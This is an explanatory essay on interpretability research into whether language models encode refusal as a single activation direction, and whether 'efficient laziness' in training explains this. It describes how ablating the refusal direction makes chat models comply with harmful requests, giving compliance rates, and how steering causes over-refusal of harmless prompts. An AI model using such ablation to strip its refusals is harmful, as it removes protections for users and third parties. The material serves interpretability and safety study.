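# Does safety fine-tuning give a language model one shared representation of refusal, and is "efficient laziness" the reason?

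## What would it mean for a model to have one representation of refusal?

In a chat model, a refusal is a reply that declines the user's request. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further on conversations, and the part of this training that teaches a model to decline some requests is called safety fine-tuning. The model gives nearly the same reply to refused requests that have little in common on the surface, such as a request for a forged prescription and a request for a computer virus.

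In 2024, researchers reported that one direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. A popular explanation, informally called "efficient laziness", is that training reuses one pathway because learning many would be less efficient. Both claims depend on what counts as one direction or pathway.

Safety fine-tuning takes two main forms. In imitation, developers supply prompts with good answers, including refusals, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In preference learning, they supply pairs of answers and push the model towards the better one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, used both. The researchers sampled several answers to each harmful prompt and, where the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, marked the refusal as preferred. They also added short harmless requests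 beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain", because the safety data would otherwise have paired short tasks almost only with refusals. Without these requests, a model might well learn to decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company moved away from training models to either comply or refuse with GPT-5 in 2025. It rewarded safe and helpful output instead, so the model may answer part of a risky question. A yes-or-no refusal score fits such a model less well than older ones.

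### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as the running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. The layers do all the processing. Each one takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. In large models the list can contain tens of thousands of numbers. Its values at a given layer and token are called an activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

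A direction is an arrow of length one in this space. How far an activation extends along the arrow is a single number, and much of the field works on the assumption that such numbers track properties of the text, such as how positive it is or what language it is in. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate a weak version of this assumption, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong version, that all do. The weak version has good support, but researchers have shown the strong one to be false for some models.

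Researchers usually find a candidate direction for refusal by taking the difference in means. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computes it from harmful and harmless instructions. Suppose a residual stream has only three numbers, and the average activation is (3, 3, 2) over the harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) over the harmless ones. Subtracting gives r = (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing r by its length gives the direction r̂ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

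Now take a new prompt with activation x = (3, 1, 1). Its extent along the direction is the dot product r̂ · x = (6 + 2 + 1)/3 = 3. The part of x that lies along the direction, its projection, is 3r̂ = (2, 2, 1). Ablation, in this setting, means subtracting that part:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ = (3, 1, 1) − (2, 2, 1) = (1, −1, 0).

The extent of x′ along r̂ is (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0, and the part perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged. Steering adds r instead. For a harmless prompt at (1, 0, 1), this gives (3, 2, 2) and raises the extent along r̂ from 1 to 4.

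In the example, harmless prompts have an average extent of 5/3. Ablation sets the extent to 0, which is not the average for either group, so it does not turn a harmful prompt's activation into a typical harmless one.

### What removal, addition and prediction can show

Something inside a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if its presence produces the behaviour. Researchers studying refusal usually test necessity by ablation, removing a direction from the model's activations to see whether it still refuses harmful requests. They usually test sufficiency by steering, adding the direction to see whether the model refuses harmless requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses a stricter test of sufficiency. The experimenter copies a component's activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks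 the relevant information, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Steering with a large multiple of a direction is a looser test because it can push the activation to values that no prompt would produce.

Either property can hold to a degree. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a different behaviour, in which a model's answers derail. The researchers removed a direction at all 80 layers, so that no later layer could restore it. Derailed answers fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 in 50 to 5 in 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour in place. This control is needed because any edit to a network does some damage, and a model too damaged to produce coherent text would also stop refusing.

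A probe is weaker evidence than either edit. It is a small classifier trained to predict a property from an activation, in this case whether the model will refuse. A probe can be almost perfectly accurate without showing necessity or sufficiency, because probing changes nothing inside the model. If harmful prompts in the test set mention weapons more often than harmless ones, a probe that detects weapon vocabulary will predict refusals well, even if the later layers that produce the refusal don't use that vocabulary. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real example in which a probe can read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model's activations, but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with refusal as its worked example. A successful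 probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may work by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrated this for single directions inside a transformer's MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention). Part of such a direction may have no connection to the output, while another part is connected but inactive on ordinary inputs, and the edit activates that second part. In one case, swapping a single direction cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 per cent, whereas swapping the whole layer's activation changed it by only 8 per cent. The residual stream, where most refusal experiments take place, seems less prone to this problem.

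Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose avoiding this problem by setting a feature only to values that occur on real prompts. In the three-number example, this means moving a harmful prompt's extent to something near 5/3 instead of to 0. They tested the approach on a published feature that responds to names the model does not know. Pushing the feature hard made the model decline to answer questions, but values from its natural range barely had this effect. A refusal direction, which they had fitted separately to check that their tests could detect a real effect, did change behaviour at natural values. The worry is therefore justified in general, but refusal looks like one of the features it affects less.

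### Three claims inside the word "single"

The weakest claim is that there is some direction whose removal reduces refusals and whose addition causes them. The right evidence for this is ablation and steering on a broad set of prompts, with random directions for comparison and a check that the model still writes sensibly. The claim allows for a second direction that would work equally well. Joshi and colleagues make this point about interventions in general, arguing that a successful one identifies one way to control the behaviour and that there may be others.

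A stronger claim is that every refusal passes through one shared intermediate step, whatever the request was about. Showing that a single direction controls refusal does not establish this. For example, a network could use two separate routes, refusing fraud requests when the first number in its activation vector exceeds 2.5 and weapons requests when the second does. Suppose harmless prompts sit at (1, 1, 0), fraud prompts at (5, 1, 0) and weapons prompts at (1, 5, 0). With equal numbers of fraud and weapons prompts, the harmful average is (3, 3, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 2, 0). This calculation always gives one vector, whether or not the refusals share a cause. Removing that direction takes a fraud prompt to (2, −2, 0) and a weapons prompt to (−2, 2, 0), both below threshold, so all refusals stop. Adding (2, 2, 0) to a harmless prompt gives (3, 3, 0), which triggers both routes.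 The direction therefore controls both kinds of refusal even though they share no intermediate step.

Finer experiments are needed to tell the two situations apart. One is to fit a direction to fraud prompts alone and check whether removing it leaves the refusal of weapons requests intact, as it would in the invented network. Another is to copy the direction's value from a refused fraud prompt into a matched harmless prompt on another subject and measure how much of the normal refusal appears. Che and Li add a test they call downstream rescue, which disturbs the model early on, restores only the candidate feature at a later point, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns. If most of it returns, the disturbance had been acting through that feature. Redundancy complicates all these tests, because when several components carry the same information, removing one changes nothing even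 though the model uses it. The candidate step also has to lie some way before the output. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so activity just before those words will look alike even if the computations that led to them had nothing in common.

The third claim is that safety fine-tuning built one mechanism. No experiment on a finished model can establish this, because a pathway that fine-tuning created could look the same as one that already existed in the pretrained model. The evidence has to come from comparing models before and after fine-tuning, or from varying the training while holding the rest fixed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) takes the second approach, training each of three pretrained models in three ways (plain imitation, imitation with written-out reasoning, and a preference method) on matched data of 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. Differences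 between the resulting mechanisms then point to the training method as the cause. Even a clear result would not explain why training had that effect, though the difficulty of learning separate pathways is one possible reason.

The distinction between these claims matters in practice because the field's wording often blurs them. A phrase like "the refusal mechanism" invites a stronger reading than the method behind it can support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half have this problem.

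### Sparse and distributed codes

A representation can be both single and distributed, and treating the two as alternatives causes further confusion. The direction in the three-number example already drew on all three numbers. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a direction might have the value 1/64 in every place, which gives it a length of exactly one. If an activation extends 10 units along that direction, zeroing any one of the 4,096 numbers lowers the extent to about 9.998. Someone who zeroed the numbers one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though removing the whole direction takes away all 10 units.

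Whether a representation looks distributed depends on the axes used to measure it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest case, in which each of two features lies along its own neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost because the rotation can be reversed. The axes of the residual stream are in theory arbitrary, since rotating everything that reads from it and writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the axes are not entirely arbitrary in trained models, and tentatively attributed this to a common training algorithm.

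A code is sparse if only a few features from a large dictionary of possible features are active on any one input. It is distributed if each feature is spread over many neurons. A code can be both, so refusal might be one feature in the dictionary and still involve thousands of neurons.

The dictionary can also have more features than the space has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store more features than they had dimensions. When the features were rarely active together, the networks did this by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, a simple decoder that discards negative readings recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, as if none were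 active. Overlap also means that ablating one feature can affect others. Removing one of these three directions shortens each of the other two by about 13 per cent, so an experiment that removes a refusal direction may also weaken features that overlap with it.

To find the dictionary's entries, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of values, most of them zero, using a formula such as c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up learned directions, each multiplied by its value in c. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many active values. Each entry in the list is called a feature or latent and has its own direction, which researchers can use to steer the model or can remove from its activations. Researchers can also use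 existing SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a public collection from Google covering its Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Counting the refusal latents in an SAE is not a very reliable way to tell whether a model has one representation of refusal. Different SAE dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, and an SAE may split a single feature of the network into several latents. The count also depends on the SAE's training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have them.

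## What does the "efficient laziness" explanation claim, and what does it predict?

Safety fine-tuning pairs many kinds of request with nearly the same refusal. A network could learn this by building a separate route from each topic to refusal, or by sending every topic through one shared intermediate step. According to the efficient laziness explanation, training tends to produce the shared step because it needs smaller weights or is learned sooner. The refusal direction that experimenters find in the residual stream would then reflect this shared step.

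The argument has two weak points. Training does not always find the most efficient arrangement, and one direction can control every refusal even when the refusals don't share a pathway, as in the hypothetical network with separate routes for fraud and weapons.

### Where the idea comes from

"Efficient laziness" is an informal phrase with no clear originator. *Take 5*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum (a site where researchers discuss AI alignment), uses "lazy" for networks that stop at the first solution they find, because a second one would not improve their score. It adds that this kind of laziness is usually efficient. However, the post is about whether AI systems learn the same concepts as people, and does not mention refusal. It also describes one problem with several solutions, whereas refusal training presents many problems that a single solution could cover.

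A remark that later writers attribute to the machine-learning researcher Lucas Beyer comes closer. He reportedly wrote in 2024 that the easiest way for a model to do well on safety data is to detect a topic from keywords and switch into a single "refusal mode". Because keywords differ by topic, such a model could still have a separate detector for each topic and share only the refusal mode.

Li and Kim (2024) proposed a related idea, the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that safety training should teach a model to choose the right direction for its reasoning and give it a refusal mechanism with fallbacks. They treat the choice of direction as a binary classification, which fits well with a shared pathway. However, their hypothesis is about what safety training has to teach, while efficient laziness is about the easiest way to learn it.

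Arditi and colleagues describe the shared pathway most clearly in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that previewed their 2024 paper. They proposed that many different harmful instructions lead the model to express one feature, and that once this feature is in the residual stream, the model writes in a "should refuse" mode. They were describing the finished model and did not argue that the pathway formed because it was efficient.

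Efficient laziness is different from "lazy training", which learning theorists use to mean training in which a model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights (*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, 2018). The weights hardly move, but the training error can fall to zero. Lazy training happens, for example, when a two-layer network starts with large random weights. The network roughly keeps its initial internal features and changes how much each one contributes to the output, so it cannot build much of a new shared pathway. If safety fine-tuning is lazy in this sense, efficient laziness is a poor explanation of how a shared pathway formed.

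### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

There is good evidence that networks often learn an easy solution and ignore others that would work as well. One form of this is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by measuring how simple an input feature is. It counts the straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to make the best use of that feature. For example, shape distinguishes swans from bears more accurately than colour, which fails for polar bears, but using shape requires a more complex boundary.

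Their main test used artificial data with many features, each enough on its own to classify every example correctly. One simple feature separated the two classes at a single threshold. In the other, more complex features, the classes alternated across five bands. The researchers trained networks on all the features together, then scrambled some features and measured how well the networks still ranked the examples, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached full accuracy when the simple one was missing from the data. In a further experiment, the simple feature could give only 95 per cent accuracy and the complex ones 100 per cent, but the networks still relied on the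 simple one and reached about 95 per cent.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, on one artificial dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and they rigorously defined the bias for these networks.

Gradient starvation can produce the same outcome. In ordinary classification training with cross-entropy loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. When one feature raises p from 0.5 to 0.999, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and the example then does very little to train the network on its other features.

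Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction q of examples also has another. Both features are perfectly informative. Suppose training stops when the network's confidence on the common feature reaches c. They proved, under some assumptions about the starting weights, that its confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is then at most

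1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^q).

For c = 99.99 per cent and q = 0.1 this is 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It classified the altered test pictures perfectly but scored 43.2 per cent on the originals, so it had learned the brightness and very little about the animals.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) later gave a formal definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof assumes that the network stays close to its linear approximation (the lazy training regime), so starvation can occur even when the weights hardly move, as may be the case in fine-tuning.

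None of this shows that a network will share a pathway between topics, because the features in these experiments compete by occurring in the same examples. Fraud prompts and weapons prompts are different examples, so a route that handles fraud does not reduce the training signal from weapons. Starvation becomes relevant if refused prompts also share something the network can already detect, such as a general sign of harm. Suppose there are 16 equally frequent topics, each with its own cue, and a general cue present in all of them. With q = 1/16, the formula gives a maximum confidence of 64 per cent for a topic's own cue alone. Training would then have taught the network to refuse mainly on the general cue. A shared step could plausibly arise this way, although the theorem covers a small network trained from scratch on two features, and a language model has far more layers and features.

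### A worked example of the cost

The argument from smaller weights does not depend on a general cue. For example, a network could have two layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. Its input has K topic features that are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. A fraud prompt activates only the fraud feature. For every topic, the network must output the same vector u, which has length one and represents refusal. The penalty is half the sum of all the squared weights. Weight decay, a common addition to the training objective, uses this penalty to pull weights towards zero.

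With separate routes, each hidden unit takes one topic as input with weight 1 and outputs u with weight 1. Half the sum of its squared weights is ½(1² + 1²) = 1, so the total for K units is K.

With a shared route, one hidden unit reads every topic with weight a and writes u with weight 1/a, so that the product is still 1. This costs

½(Ka² + 1/a²),

which is smallest when a² = 1/√K and then equals √K. For K = 16, the unit reads each topic with weight ½ and writes with weight 2, at a cost of ½(16 × ¼ + 4) = 4. The separate routes cost 16. Partial sharing falls in between, since four units that each handle four topics cost 2 apiece, or 8 in total.

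The shared unit has a lower penalty because every topic uses the same outgoing weight, which is counted only once. Adding a seventeenth topic requires one more incoming weight of ½ on the shared unit, which raises the penalty by 0.125, whereas giving that topic its own unit would raise it by 1.

No other wiring brings half the sum of the squared weights below 4. This follows from a general rule in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024). Any matrix is a sum of independent components, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength, called a singular value. When a network computes a matrix as the product of two layers, half the sum of the squared weights is at least the sum of the singular values, and the best wiring reaches that minimum. If all 16 topics map to u, the matrix has a single component,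 with strength √16 = 4.

Suppose instead that each topic needs its own response, at right angles to all the others. There are then 16 components of strength 1, so the minimum is 16 and sharing gives no reduction. The case for a shared pathway therefore depends on how similar the responses are.

Real refusals are probably somewhere between these extremes, with some of the reply common to every topic and some of it specific. To model this, give topic i the response

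rᵢ = √0.8 u + √0.2 vᵢ,

where the private parts vᵢ have length one and are at right angles to u and to each other. Any two responses now have a cosine of 0.8. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The squared strengths of the components are 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, once, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, fifteen times. The minimum cost is

√13 + 15√0.2 ≈ 3.6 + 6.7 ≈ 10.3.

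That is less than 16 but much more than 4. The network that minimizes this quantity has one large component that all the topics share and fifteen small ones that distinguish them. Experimenters could therefore truthfully report either that a single direction dominates or that there are several. Efficient laziness predicts exactly one direction only if the responses are identical.

Weight decay can remove the tail of small components. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that when a two-layer linear network minimises squared error with weight decay of strength λ, each component shrinks by λ, and any component that would otherwise be λ or smaller disappears. They confirmed this in simulations by gradually raising λ. Their result applies directly to the example if each topic supplies one training case. With λ = 0.5, the shared component falls from about 3.6 to 3.1, and all fifteen small ones, at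 about 0.45, vanish. The network would then answer every topic in the same direction, even though the training responses pointed in different directions. If the training responses were at right angles to each other, all 16 components would survive at half strength.

### When training would find the cheaper wiring

Both wirings in the example fit the data perfectly. If a network already has 16 separate routes, merging them doesn't reduce its error, so something else has to favour the shared wiring.

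Weight decay is one candidate. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of gradient descent, half the sum of the squared weights approaches the sum of the components' strengths exponentially fast, long before training finishes. They also found that weight decay reduced the number of substantial components in the attention layers of the models they trained, and saw signs of the same effect in the weights of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The pressure exists because these layers multiply two matrices. If a network stored the whole mapping in one matrix, weight decay would shrink all the components evenly and leave their number unchanged. Developers commonly use weight decay in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the condition is realistic. However, convergence is slower when the decay is weaker, and a brief round of safety fine-tuning may end before the decay has much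 effect. The extra compression also damaged some of the language models in their experiments, so we should not assume that training produces sharing because sharing works better.

Small starting weights can lead to sharing without any weight decay. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks in which switches open one pathway for each input and close the rest. It describes learning as a race between these pathways. When a weight lies on many pathways, examples from all of them train it, so it grows faster than a weight on only one.

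In one of their experiments, the network had seven input domains and seven output domains, with a common layer in the middle. The researchers trained each input domain with only four of the output domains, covering 28 of the 49 possible routes. All 28 trained routes used the middle weights, while only four used the weights for any given input domain. The middle weights grew faster, as the theory predicted. An item also came to have the same internal representation whichever domain it arrived from, and the network performed perfectly on the 21 untrained routes. The design forced all the routes through the middle layer but did not force them to use a common representation there. When the starting weights are large, however, the network learns separate representations instead.

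Likewise, in the 16-topic example, every refusal in the data trains the outgoing weight of a shared unit, whereas only the fraud prompts train the outgoing weight of a fraud unit. If both weights start small, the shared unit's weight should grow faster.

Fine-tuning, however, starts from a pretrained model with many existing features rather than from small weights, and this affects how much the weights must change to produce refusals. Suppose pretraining had left a hidden unit that responds with strength 1 to all 16 topics, perhaps because they all involve harm. One new outgoing weight of 1 would then produce all the refusals. Half the squared change in the weights would be 0.5, compared with 4 for building a shared unit from nothing. Efficient laziness would still explain why the model uses one pathway, but pretraining would have built most of that pathway. Weight decay does not favour small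 changes from the pretrained weights, because it pulls weights towards zero and not towards their pretrained values. A short training run with small steps may favour such changes in practice.

Researchers also can't tell from the algebra whether a general solution has smaller weights than a narrow one in an actual language model, so they have to measure it.

Even if a model has one refusal direction, we may learn little from it about which wiring the model has. In the example, both networks write to u and give the same output for every possible input, so no test of behaviour can separate them. An experiment on the output can't separate them either, because removing u there stops all 16 refusals in both networks. The networks differ in the hidden layer, where silencing the shared unit stops every refusal and silencing the fraud unit stops only refusals of fraud. A direction near the output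 of a language model is ambiguous in the same way.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

A rival explanation is that the shared structure comes from pretraining. A footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* supports this view, citing research which suggests that fine-tuning refines existing circuits, or nudges activations towards regions that already produce the desired behaviour, more than it builds new circuits. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* also reported that pretrained models refuse some harmful requests before any chat training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found causal effects on refusal in the first layer of nearly all its fine-tuned models and concluded that concepts of harm come from pretraining, but that inference is weak without a comparison to the base model.

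Another possibility is that the topics share only the stock opening of a refusal, and nothing before it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how much the model refused. Separate routes to a common output would produce this result, but so would the intermediate case in the worked example, where each response combines a large common part with a small private one.

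The single direction could also be partly an artefact of measurement, since the difference in means always returns exactly one vector. Scoring can add to the problem. In their forum post, Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry", so a direction that only made those phrases more or less likely would score well. To guard against this when they removed the direction, they also had a separate model judge whether the replies were safe. When they added the direction to harmless prompts, they used the phrase list alone. Such an artefact would not make the effects on behaviour unreal, but it could make refusal look simpler than it is.

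The explanations predict different results in four kinds of experiment.

| Explanation | New refusal topics | Varied refusal wording | Base models | Upstream features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient laziness | Quick to learn; removing the old direction also stops the new refusals | A smaller shared part and a larger topic-specific tail | No shared step that controls refusal yet | Topics converge well before the reply |
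| Inherited from pretraining | Easy if the base model already groups the topic with harm, harder if not | Little change | A similar direction already controls refusal | The shared feature exists before fine-tuning |
| Shared output only | A new route that ends in the old direction | The direction splits as the wordings diverge | A direction works wherever the model can write a refusal | Topics stay separate until just before the reply |
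| Measurement artefact | The old direction controls new refusals poorly | Results depend on how the experimenter scores refusal | Any fitted direction does little more than a random one | No stable shared feature across prompt sets |

More than one row can be true of the same model. For example, a model might inherit a feature for harm and learn during fine-tuning to use it for other kinds of refusal too.

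The wording test is hard to interpret because u, the vector that the network writes in the worked example, need not correspond to particular words. A language model could represent the decision to decline in a single way and choose the phrasing later, token by token. Training on a hundred different phrasings might then leave the shared component intact. That result would count against the shared-output explanation but would do little to weaken efficient laziness.

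A new topic is most informative if the base model does not already associate it with harm. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about gardening. If these refusals pass through the same upstream step as refusals of weapons requests, an inherited concept of harm cannot easily explain the overlap, but the efficiency of reusing an existing step can. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used a similar design, training models in sequence to decline questions they could not answer and to decline harmful requests. Models that learned the safety refusals first lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly, so the main comparison used the opposite order. An experiment on a new topic would also need to try both orders, because a pathway may be easier to reuse in one than in the other.

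## What did the experiments that found a single refusal direction show?

Most later work on refusal directions starts from experiments that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that they could remove to stop most refusals of harmful requests, or add to cause refusals of harmless ones. This is good evidence that some direction controls refusal, which is the weakest of the claims about a single direction. It supports the claim of a shared pathway less directly.

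### How the experiment worked

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They calculated the difference between the two mean activations at every layer, for each of the fixed tokens that the chat format places between the request and the reply. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers kept only candidates that caused refusals of harmless prompts when added and hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when removed. From these, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal on a separate set of harmful prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because removing a direction close to the output might only block the word "I", which begins many refusals.

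They then tested removing the direction on 100 new harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and privacy. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that a separate model classified as safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent. Some replies were safe without being refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B without its refusal direction explained that the Earth is round.

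Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Judging by first-token probabilities on the harmless prompts from the selection stage, adding the vector made a refusal almost certain in Llama-3 8B but only about as likely as not in Llama-3 70B. The researchers added the vector at one layer but removed it at every layer, so the removal results can't be used to determine how many layers contribute to it.

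Removing the direction did little damage to the models' general abilities. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores fell by less than 1 per cent on average, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects close to those that models refuse. In one example, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise that governments are hiding alien ships, while the edited model suggested reasons why they might. The direction may therefore affect how readily a model contradicts its user as well as whether it refuses.

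### Does the result imply a bottleneck?

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes the "should refuse" feature as a bottleneck, which would explain why removing the feature blocks refusal and adding it induces refusal. These results are weaker evidence for a bottleneck if the rival explanations also predict them.

The researchers chose the vector for its effect on refusal, so the experiment is a good way to find a vector that controls refusal if one exists. The effect is real, because it held on prompts that were not used to choose the vector. But picking the best of 160 candidates does not show that the others would have failed.

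Averaging over mixed topics also favours whatever the topics share. Suppose each of ten topics moves the activation away from the harmless average by a common vector of length 1 plus a private vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Averaging over the topics leaves the common vector at full length but shrinks the private part to √10/10 ≈ 0.32. The difference in means then has a cosine of 0.95 with the common vector, compared with 0.71 for any single topic's shift. It would point almost entirely in the common direction, even though half of each topic's shift, by squared length, is private.

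Still, the result is evidence against wholly separate routes. The invented network with one route for fraud and another for weapons passed both tests, but a similar network with more routes would fail. Suppose there are ten, each with its own number in the activation vector. Harmless prompts have 1 in every place, and a fraud prompt has 5 in the fraud place and 1 elsewhere. The difference in means is 0.4 in every place. Removing that direction subtracts the average of the ten numbers, 1.4, from each of them, so the fraud number falls only to 3.6. Adding the difference in means to a harmless prompt raises each number only to 1.4. Removal would stop the refusal only if the threshold were above 3.6, and addition would cause one only if it were below 1.4, so no threshold would let the network pass both tests.

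This argument assumes that activations on harmless prompts have only a small component along the direction. That seems true of the real models, since Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction left those activations close to their normal range. It is therefore hard to explain how one vector controls refusals in ten categories unless the topics have something in common by the layer where the researchers measured it.

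They could still share only an output. The depth of the chosen layer helps somewhat in judging this. It was layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 25 of 80 in Llama-3 70B, which leaves most of the network still to run, but layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. None of this shows how a model computes the direction from the request. The researchers first tried to trace the circuit behind refusal, and they found its rough outline but gained little insight from it.

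The forum post also reported that, from the middle layers on, the axis along which the activations varied most separated harmful from harmless prompts, and that after a certain layer this axis matched the difference between the two groups' means. The researchers called this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. However, any two equally large groups of prompts will give the same result if their means are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group, as those of recipes and legal contracts probably are.

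### The exception in Llama-2

A further test in the same paper found a substantial exception. The researchers used 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and gave each model its default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, among other things, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. The researchers then used a classifier to measure how often each model complied after its refusal direction was removed.

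| Model, direction removed | Compliance with system prompt | Compliance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The content of the system prompt is not the whole explanation, since compliance fell only to 75.5 per cent when the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to Qwen 7B. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. Across 12 system prompts, average compliance was 30.0 per cent for Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7 per cent for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points).

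A direction can be necessary for most refusals in one setting but not in another, even within the same model. With its system prompt in place, Llama-2 7B still failed to comply with about three-quarters of the requests after its refusal direction was removed. The model may also refuse by following the system prompt's instruction to avoid harmful content, much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French.

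Alternatively, the system prompt may change the refusal direction. The researchers fitted the vector without a system prompt, so it may have missed part of what the model uses when one is present. Fitting a new vector with the system prompt in place would help decide between these explanations. If removing the new vector restored compliance, Llama-2 would still have one controlling direction in each setting. Some of the failures may also have been evasive or useless answers, because the classifier counted compliance, not refusal.

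Arditi and colleagues described their paper as an existence proof and said their method of finding the direction was probably not the best one. They also said that the direction might represent harm or danger, or have no meaning that people could easily name, and that the finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### Was a single direction to be expected?

Researchers had steered refusal before. Arditi and colleagues recount that Panickssery and colleagues found a refusal direction in 2023 by comparing answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering with it changed multiple-choice answers but had little effect on refusals in longer replies. The same year, Zou and colleagues found directions for harmfulness in the model Vicuna 13B, and adding one raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

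When the forum post appeared, Andy Zou objected that his team had already shown the result, and pointed to a public demonstration in which steering suppressed a refusal. Arditi and colleagues replied that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, but they added a section on related work to the post. The idea of controlling refusal with a direction was not new. Their contribution was to suppress refusal consistently across many models with little other damage.

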